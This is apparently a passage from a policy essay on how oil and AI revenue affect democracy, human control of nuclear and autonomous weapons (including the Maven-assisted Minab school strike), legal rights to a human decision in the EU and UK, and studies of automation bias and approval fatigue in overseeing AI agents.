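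This timing supports the rentier state theory, because a ruler cannot spend profits that a foreign company keeps. But Andersen and Ross could not show that nationalisation caused the change, since they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. Their estimate also depends on the year they chose as the turning point. An extra $2,600 of yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Even then, oil explains only about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' scores. Andersen and Ross think these averages understate the effect on autocracies, because they include democracies, which oil seems not to harm.

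Smith and Waldner remain sceptical, and think the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also think the small Gulf states reflect survivorship bias. Oil and British protection helped places like Qatar survive as separate countries, while Saudi Arabia absorbed Ha'il, Asir and other small Arabian states, so these never entered the data. Elsewhere, Indonesia and Latin American oil producers became democratic. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of many studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied a good deal between regions.

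The evidence is strongest for a narrower claim, that oil helps existing autocracies survive. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and classified each as a democracy or an autocracy. The more an autocracy depended on resource income, the less likely it was to become a democracy. Resource income made no appreciable difference to whether a democracy survived.

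### Why Norway fared differently

When drillers found a large oil field off Norway in 1969, the country had had an elected parliament for 155 years, and all adults had been able to vote for more than half a century. Judges, journalists and opposition parties could already watch what ministers did with money, and voters could remove a government that misused it. In Saudi Arabia, the royal family controlled the oil income before the country had institutions that could restrain them. Wiens and colleagues argue that democracy survived in Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States because such institutions existed before the oil income arrived.

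*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of countries that had similar histories but no comparable oil discoveries. Democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparisons. India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change, but two countries are not many to rely on. The main test also examines a different situation from the arrival of new money, because it starts from the year when new discoveries peaked. Masi and Ricciuti chose that year because they expected rulers to guard the remaining oil more closely once they saw it running out.

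Having democracy before oil may be neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy to last. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credited oil with helping to end military rule in Venezuela and then sustaining its democracy for decades. Venezuela later became an autocracy while still living on oil. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe a rival view that resource income stabilises whatever kind of government already exists. If so, it would matter a great deal who held power when a state began to live on income from AI.

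Norway is also weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the Norwegian state never stopped needing its people. By Ross's figures, fuel exports made up 13% of its economy in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases and serve as conscripts. Their experience shows that a democracy can handle a large extra income, but not what would happen if that income replaced everything the state gets from its citizens.

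Norway's politicians also keep most of the oil money out of the yearly budget. A 1990 law created a national investment fund, which was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025. Since 2001 a guideline has limited yearly withdrawals, at first to about 4% of the fund's value and since 2017 to about 3%. Parliament could change the guideline with an ordinary vote, so it will last only as long as the main parties support it.

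### Alaska's protected savings and unprotected dividend

Alaska is closer to being a democracy that does not need its people's taxes. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, and for decades oil provided most of the money its legislators could freely spend. Federal courts and federal elections also protect Alaskans, so the state is a less severe test than an independent country would be. Even with these protections, oil may make state elections less competitive. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states since the 1920s that linked oil and coal income to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

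In 1969 Alaska sold drilling rights for about $900 million, and its politicians spent most of the money within a few years. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal can be invested but not spent. The amendment is still in force fifty years later, and to change it legislators would need two-thirds of both houses and then a majority of voters.

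The amendment did not protect the fund's earnings. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay part of them to every resident as a yearly dividend, partly to give people a personal reason to defend the fund. Payments began in 1982. An ordinary statute set the formula, which gave residents about half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no.

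The formula held for more than thirty years. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state, which had no income tax, ran a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court in 2017. The state constitution generally forbids legislators to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The court decided that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it. The ban on reserving revenue defeated the dividend as a check, but it is a check itself, since it keeps spending under the legislature's yearly control, much as Parliament's votes on taxes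 do in Britain.

Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to pay the full dividend under the old formula, but the legislature refused to fund it. Earlier that year it had passed a law allowing the state to withdraw about 5% of the fund's value annually, which now has to pay for schools and other services as well as dividends. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, when oil prices were high, but only $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, that was slightly less than the previous low of $331 in 1984. The old formula was still law, but it no longer determined the payment.

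Alaskans had a clear reason to defend the dividend and the votes to elect a governor who supported it. But they did nothing in exchange for the money, so someone who lost half a dividend had nothing to withhold, whereas a worker whose pay is cut can stop working. The fund's principal was safer because spending it required the voters' agreement.

### From oil to AI

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could give governments and companies the same incentives that oil does, and called this the intelligence curse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to invest less in its people. They also argue that companies pay good wages because they need skilled staff, and would have no reason to if AI did the work. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue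 in 2022, so a large rise in that share would be a warning sign.

They expect the curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace.

Oil states do not support the simplest version of the argument, in which people become poor once the state stops needing their work. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which favours taxing the use of AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Oman is a bad example. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared it with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income of about $8,000 per person. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from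 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. In the early 1970s Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south and quickly expanded public services. Drago and Laine accept that this happens but doubt the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones. They think even a generous welfare state depends on people being able to threaten the ruler.

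The Gulf also gives a rough idea of life in a country that does not need its citizens' labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Citizens live well, often on government salaries, but cannot vote their rulers out. These countries need their foreign workers far more but give them even less say, much as Venice needed its sailors and shipbuilders but gave them little say.

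### Soldiers, workers and the vote

Von Knebel argues that rulers once shared power partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers, as well as taxes. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies if they also extended political rights, which may be why most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Industrial employers needed workers with some education, so public schooling benefited the rich as well as the poor. Von Knebel gives less weight to the fear of armed citizens, because countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic.

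Automated weapons and AI workers would remove both of these reasons. But history only partly fits the theory. French men gained the vote in 1848, and New Zealand's women in 1893, without a major war. The Soviet Union raised an enormous army and educated its workers without holding free elections.

People could also keep the vote after the conditions that won it for them had gone. Wiens and colleagues found some reason for hope: resource income made new democracies less likely but did not make existing ones end sooner. Like Norway, however, other democracies with oil still needed their people as soldiers and workers, and usually as taxpayers too, so their survival cannot show what would happen if all of these needs disappeared together.

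### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

A government that owns an oil field can collect money from it for decades, and nobody can move the field abroad. An AI company has to keep buying chips and improving its systems to stay ahead of rivals. If several companies sell similar systems, competition pushes prices down towards cost, so customers get most of the benefit, leaving less profit to tax. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can also move their profits on paper to low-tax countries.

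This is a good objection to the idea that a government could easily fund itself from AI. It is less reassuring for workers, because cheap AI would compete with them whether or not the companies selling it made much profit. A government short of AI revenue might still want to tax its people, but it could raise little from those who had lost their wages.

Competition to attract AI companies could also give them the leverage that citizens lost. Wiens and colleagues see democratic institutions partly as a bargain, in which rulers accept limits so that people with movable wealth will pay taxes and lend them money. A government that depended on AI companies might offer their owners reliable courts and a say over taxes, as Venice did for its merchant nobles, and offer everyone else very little. If AI wealth is instead hard to move, because it is tied up in data centres and power stations, von Knebel's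 argument suggests that its owners would have more reason to oppose letting a majority set taxes, since they could not escape them.

But oil states may understate the effect of AI, because they still need some human workers. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's exports. The following February, the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's last government fell. Oil had freed the Shah from depending on taxpayers, but he still needed a fairly small number of oil workers and a large number of soldiers. A ruler whose AI systems ran the wells and the army would not have faced either problem, but automating only the tax office would not have helped.

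## Human decisions over nuclear and autonomous weapons

Governments have kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons since 1945, even when a machine could have reacted faster, and even though automated weapons would spare rulers the risk of disobedient soldiers. They have done much less to protect human judgement in conventional strikes, where AI now helps to choose targets.

### Who can launch a nuclear weapon

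An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. The president would normally consult advisers first, but does not need the agreement of the defence secretary, the generals or Congress. The president reads out a code to prove their identity, and officers at a command centre then send a coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. Several controls make it hard for anyone else to use the weapons.

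| Control | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person launching or tampering with a weapon alone | Two people acting together, or obeying a valid order |
| Coded locks | A thief, an ally or a rogue unit using a weapon without the code | Use by anyone who has the code |
| Chain of authority | A general starting a nuclear war on his own initiative | Any order from the president |

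In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second pair of officers in another centre has to do the same.

By the early 1960s, the United States had placed nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes with a single American soldier guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons there. Some officers objected that a missing code could make a weapon useless in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept a similar code for Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, this was a clear case of formal survival, in which the lock stayed in place but did little to prevent an unauthorized launch.

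None of these controls limits the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, and in 2017 the general in charge of American nuclear forces, John Hyten, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal. But a launch crew sees only a short coded message, so it cannot judge the president's reasons.

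### How the Soviet Union automated part of the decision

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered a response, so the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to people who worked on it, senior leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, and the system checked whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders directly to the surviving missiles.

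Soviet planners considered removing the bunker officers too, but decided against it. Perimeter kept a human decision, but moved it from the country's leaders to a few duty officers and took away the missile crews' chance to refuse. Its defenders argue that it made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning might be false.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false warning.

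### Promises about AI and nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2024 statement is narrower because it doesn't cover the information that leads to the decision. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have only six minutes to respond to a warning on a radar screen. If an AI system assessed the warning and recommended a response, and the president approved it within those six minutes, a person would still have made the decision. Neither statement is a treaty or lets countries inspect each other's systems, and Russia joined neither.

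American law goes a little further. The defence act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it attaches no penalty to this policy. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and others would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

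### Why leaders defend this check

A general or a machine that could launch nuclear weapons alone would take the country's most important decision away from its leader. Leaders therefore have a strong reason to keep the decision for themselves, and they control the codes, appointments and budgets needed to do so. Nuclear controls mostly help the most powerful person in the government restrain everyone below, whereas the limits on the Venetian doge lasted because powerful nobles wanted to restrain him.

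Proposals to check presidents themselves have been less successful. Since 2016, Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a president can use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has never agreed to this.

Leaders also relax the check when they fear they will not survive to use it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, and Perimeter served a similar purpose. A leader's self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect a person to keep the final say over nuclear weapons in peacetime. It does much less to protect lower-ranking officers who might refuse an order, since a leader who wanted quick obedience could gain from replacing them.

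### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule for conventional weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The design of both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

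The department made small changes in 2017 and issued a new version in January 2023. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out in an annotated copy that the sentence on human judgement had not changed. The Arms Control Association noted that the department again did not explain "appropriate levels".

American diplomats have argued that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so its crew can use their judgement only in deciding when to switch it on and when to stop it. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each target, but it does require tests under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Several defensive systems are exempt from that review, as are some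 that use non-lethal force against equipment.

The rule has other gaps. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the rule binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The department can also rewrite the rule without asking Congress.

The most important gap for AI may be that the Department of Defense's 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets does not fire anything, so it appears to fall outside the directive even if it largely determines what a weapon hits. This looks like a case of drift, because the directive concentrates on the moment of attack while AI has taken over much of the work that comes before it.

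### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, is software of this kind. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should attack a target, from what direction and with which munitions.

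The war began on 28 February 2026. Using Maven, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. People still reviewed the targets, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that they had very little time to do so, and that this made meaningful human control harder.

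People had good reason to check Maven's output. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

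The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and an American intelligence database still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays officials' accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Years before the attack, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and a wall between the school and the compound. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody updated the main database that officers used for targeting.

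Officers were already supposed to catch such mistakes by checking old target records against newer images, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three people told CNN that the targeting software had displayed warnings to do this, and that officers ignored them for "expediency".

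People disagree about how much to blame AI. The officials in Chennamkulath's account listed heavy reliance on it among the causes, along with the old record and the rush to strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others familiar with the campaign said people were at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021.

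Those earlier strikes show that human approval can fail without Maven. At Minab, too, the original mistake was in a database that people maintained. But Maven made the pace of the campaign possible, and an old error in a target list matters more when an army can attack most of the list within days. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, that pace also helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake.

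The investigation's findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Investigators gave them to the military command for the region in April, Egypt Independent reported. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

In other cases the information may not exist. When the monitoring group Airwars asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, a military spokesperson said the armed forces could not tell which ones had relied on machine learning. Without such records, neither Congress nor a court can find out whether human approval works worse when AI recommends the target.

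### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. They met under a 1980s treaty on conventional weapons whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the members told a group of experts to draft international rules during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had wanted a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference,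 called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The consensus rule protects countries from obligations they have not accepted, but it also allowed the states with the most to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons to delay it while the technology improved. Those states have little of the self-interest that protects nuclear controls, because a machine that chooses which truck to bomb does not threaten a president's authority, and waiting for a person to decide may let the truck escape. Civilians near the target have the most to gain from careful review, but they usually live in another country and have no vote or other leverage over the government attacking them.

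A binding agreement might also fail to cover systems like Maven. The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. If an officer has to press a button before each strike, the weapon does not fit that description, even if the officer knows very little about the target.

### How long an approval needs to take

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many people can review targets at once and armed forces choose many of their opening targets before a war begins.

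Suppose it takes 20 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent satellite image and look for signs of civilian use. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours of work, which 14 people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. A two-hour review of each target would need about 83 people on duty. A large military could staff even that, so a shortage of people is a poor reason to skip the check. But the number of reviewers has to grow with the number of targets. If AI let the same force find 10,000 targets a day, the 20-minute check would need about 139 people on duty, and commanders would be tempted to shorten it rather than add reviewers.

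This may already have happened elsewhere. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts had to check each target independently.

A reviewer with twenty seconds has no time to look up anything new. More time doesn't help if the reviewer sees only the information the system has already used. Before the Minab strike, an officer could have studied the database entry for an hour and still approved the attack, but a recent image might have revealed the playground within a minute. Petrov had only minutes in 1983, but he had his own reason to doubt the satellites.

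The person approving a planned strike needs enough time to check the facts most likely to be wrong against a separate source, and to call off the attack if they are wrong. The time needed varies by weapon. A crew defending a ship cannot make these checks for each incoming missile, so the approval that matters is the earlier one to switch on the ship's gun, which covers everything the gun then fires at.

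Commanders could test reviewers during exercises by adding deliberate mistakes, such as a school with an outdated label, to the list of proposed targets. If reviewers approved most of these mistakes, giving them more time might not help by itself. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. An officer who has just approved several hundred correct targets may no longer be looking for mistakes.

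## The right to a human decision: law since 1978 and how reviewers perform

Military rules on human approval are mostly internal to the armed forces, so the people under attack cannot invoke them. In civilian life, French law has limited automated judgements about people since 1978. The European Union (EU) later gave people a right they can invoke when an automated decision denies them a loan or a job. These protections have lasted nearly fifty years, but they help only if the human reviewer can spot a mistake and is willing to correct it.

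### France's two rules of 1978

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The public reaction led to a data protection law in January 1978. Under the version that the Sénat passed at first reading, a court judging someone's behaviour could not base its decision on an automated profile at all, while a government office or a company could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision.

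The rule for courts has held up well. In 2018 French legislators had to adapt the law to new EU rules. *Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) added exceptions for other decisions but kept a ban on court decisions based on profiling. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) kept a similar ban in the part of the bill on criminal justice.

The rule for offices and companies was easier to satisfy, because a clerk could sign each decision. In 2018 France also let government offices make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council accepted this, but not for systems that can rewrite their own rules without the office's control. Professional and financial interests may partly explain why the two rules fared so differently, since judges have a professional interest in keeping decisions for themselves, while an office can save money by automating them.

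### From a French rule to a European right

The EU adopted the French idea in a 1995 directive and strengthened it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

| Law | What the person gains | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 1995, Article 15 | A right not to face an important decision that rests only on an automated assessment of their character, work or credit | Contracts, and decisions that a law allows with safeguards |
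| GDPR, Article 22 | The same right for any important decision made only by automated means | Decisions necessary for a contract, explicit consent, and decisions that a law allows |
| EU AI Act of 2024, Article 14 | Trained overseers for high-risk systems, but no personal right to a human decision | Systems outside the high-risk list, and some that only prepare a human decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A right to be told of the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene | Companies may automate most decisions; stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records |

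If a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the GDPR still lets the customer give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. European regulators have advised that this reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a signature alone should not count as human intervention.

People rarely used the 1995 version of the right. In 2017 the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave judged it poorly understood and easy to avoid. Countries disagreed on whether it banned automated decisions or only let people object to them.

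The GDPR added fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but few automated decisions reach a court or regulator. A 2022 study of automated decisions by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, drew on just over 70 European court rulings and regulators' decisions. Companies do not normally publish how many customers ask for a human review or how often the review changes the result, so the right may work more often than these cases suggest.

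When regulators do act, the penalties tend to be modest. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why its system rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit.

Uber drivers have had more success because they organised. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how they defended their rights at work by using their right to see their data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic. A union supported the drivers, which fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding that rights work better when an organisation defends them. People who are refused a credit card by a bank usually have no such help.

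### The SCHUFA judgment

The word "solely" left an obvious loophole because companies could split a decision between two firms. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

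If the courts had accepted this, she would have had nobody to question. The bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as having made a decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. In February 2025 the court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. That case began when a company refused an Austrian customer a phone contract costing about €10 a month.

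These rulings closed much of the gap, but lenders can still argue about what "strongly" means. A bank that combines a score with its own records and a short interview may fall outside the rule, even if the score determines most of its decisions.

### A duty to provide overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The people overseeing them must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. When a system identifies someone from a face or another physical feature, two people normally have to confirm the match separately.

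*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of Article 14 as reducing risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. A good overseer could catch mistakes that the applicant would never discover. But an applicant who suspects the overseer was careless cannot use Article 14 to demand a new decision. Another article gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, and they can also complain to a regulator.

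### Britain reverses the starting point

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended abolishing Article 22, but ministers dropped the idea after a public consultation. Parliament passed a milder change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

Before the change, a British lender needed one of the three exceptions to automate an important decision. Now it can usually do so if it tells the customer and offers human review afterwards. The customer can still get that review but has to find out about it and ask. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could weaken the safeguard without a new Act.

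Supporters of the British change argue that companies were avoiding useful automation because the old exceptions were unclear. A quick automated decision with a proper appeal may also be better for most customers than a slow human one. That depends on how many people with a good case appeal.

### The European proposals on Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The law firm Steptoe said its GDPR amendments would "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to face an automated decision with a list of conditions under which companies could make one. It also wanted to let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision.

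By March 2026 the member governments seemed to have removed the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But part of the plan came back in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, recital 38 again describes a right not to face a solely automated decision, and adds that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if "the decision could also be taken by a human".

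This could matter a great deal for consumers. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary for a loan contract, because a bank could always ask an employee to assess the loan. On the draft's reading, the exception might cover most loans and many other everyday contracts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, argues that new exemptions might change little, because the regulators who have read the GDPR very broadly would read any exemptions narrowly unless the EU also reformed enforcement.

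The governments agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, and Article 22 remains unchanged until they finish.

The package could also affect how people learn that they have a case. The Commission proposed treating a request for personal data as abusive if it was made for purposes other than data protection. That rule might have hindered Uber drivers seeking evidence for a dispute with the company. The May draft focuses on harmful intent instead, though its examples include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". According to Turki, a European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's plan would weaken the data rights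 of all workers in the EU.

### High-risk duties that have not started

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Parliament approved the delay in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member governments approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

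The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No company has yet had to comply with Article 14, so its effect on decisions is unknown. Meanwhile, companies are choosing systems and reorganising staff around them, which could make proper oversight more expensive to add later.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

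In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. The policies could also do harm, because an agency could defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who made the final decision, and that official would take the blame. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it is suitable and that their plan for human oversight works.

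Experiments on automation bias support Green's concern. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two co-authors gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that warned them of problems. Students without the computer noticed about 97% of the problems, while those with it noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to flag. When the computer recommended something that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

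Experts do better, but sometimes not by much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. The researchers chose the wrong suggestions themselves, so the study shows how far a bad suggestion can mislead doctors but doesn't measure how often real systems mislead them.

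Workplace pressure can also discourage people from overriding software. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Some told researchers that they lacked time or worried about how their managers would react. The low rate doesn't by itself prove that clerks were careless, since they would also have left correct results unchanged. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the scheme.

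### What happened to doctors who worked with AI

Reviewers may also get worse at the work they review. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a small camera. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks possible growths on the screen.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience was not the cause.

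But the study was observational, and something other than lost skill may have changed. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study covered 1,382 examinations in the second period and 795 in the first. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other causes are still possible. The study gives good reason to test for skill loss in a proper trial, but it is weaker evidence of how large the loss is.

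### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise them.

An AI agent might search files, write code and send messages faster than anyone can read what it has done, stopping now and then to ask for approval. The user has to judge each step as an expert would, remember the overall plan and foresee what could go wrong, while doing their own work. After many harmless requests, people stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests. Many of those approvals were probably correct, but users who approve so many requests get little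 practice at refusing them.

Over time, the user also does less of the underlying work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators hand over the routine cases that kept them in practice, but still have to handle the rare and difficult ones the machine cannot.

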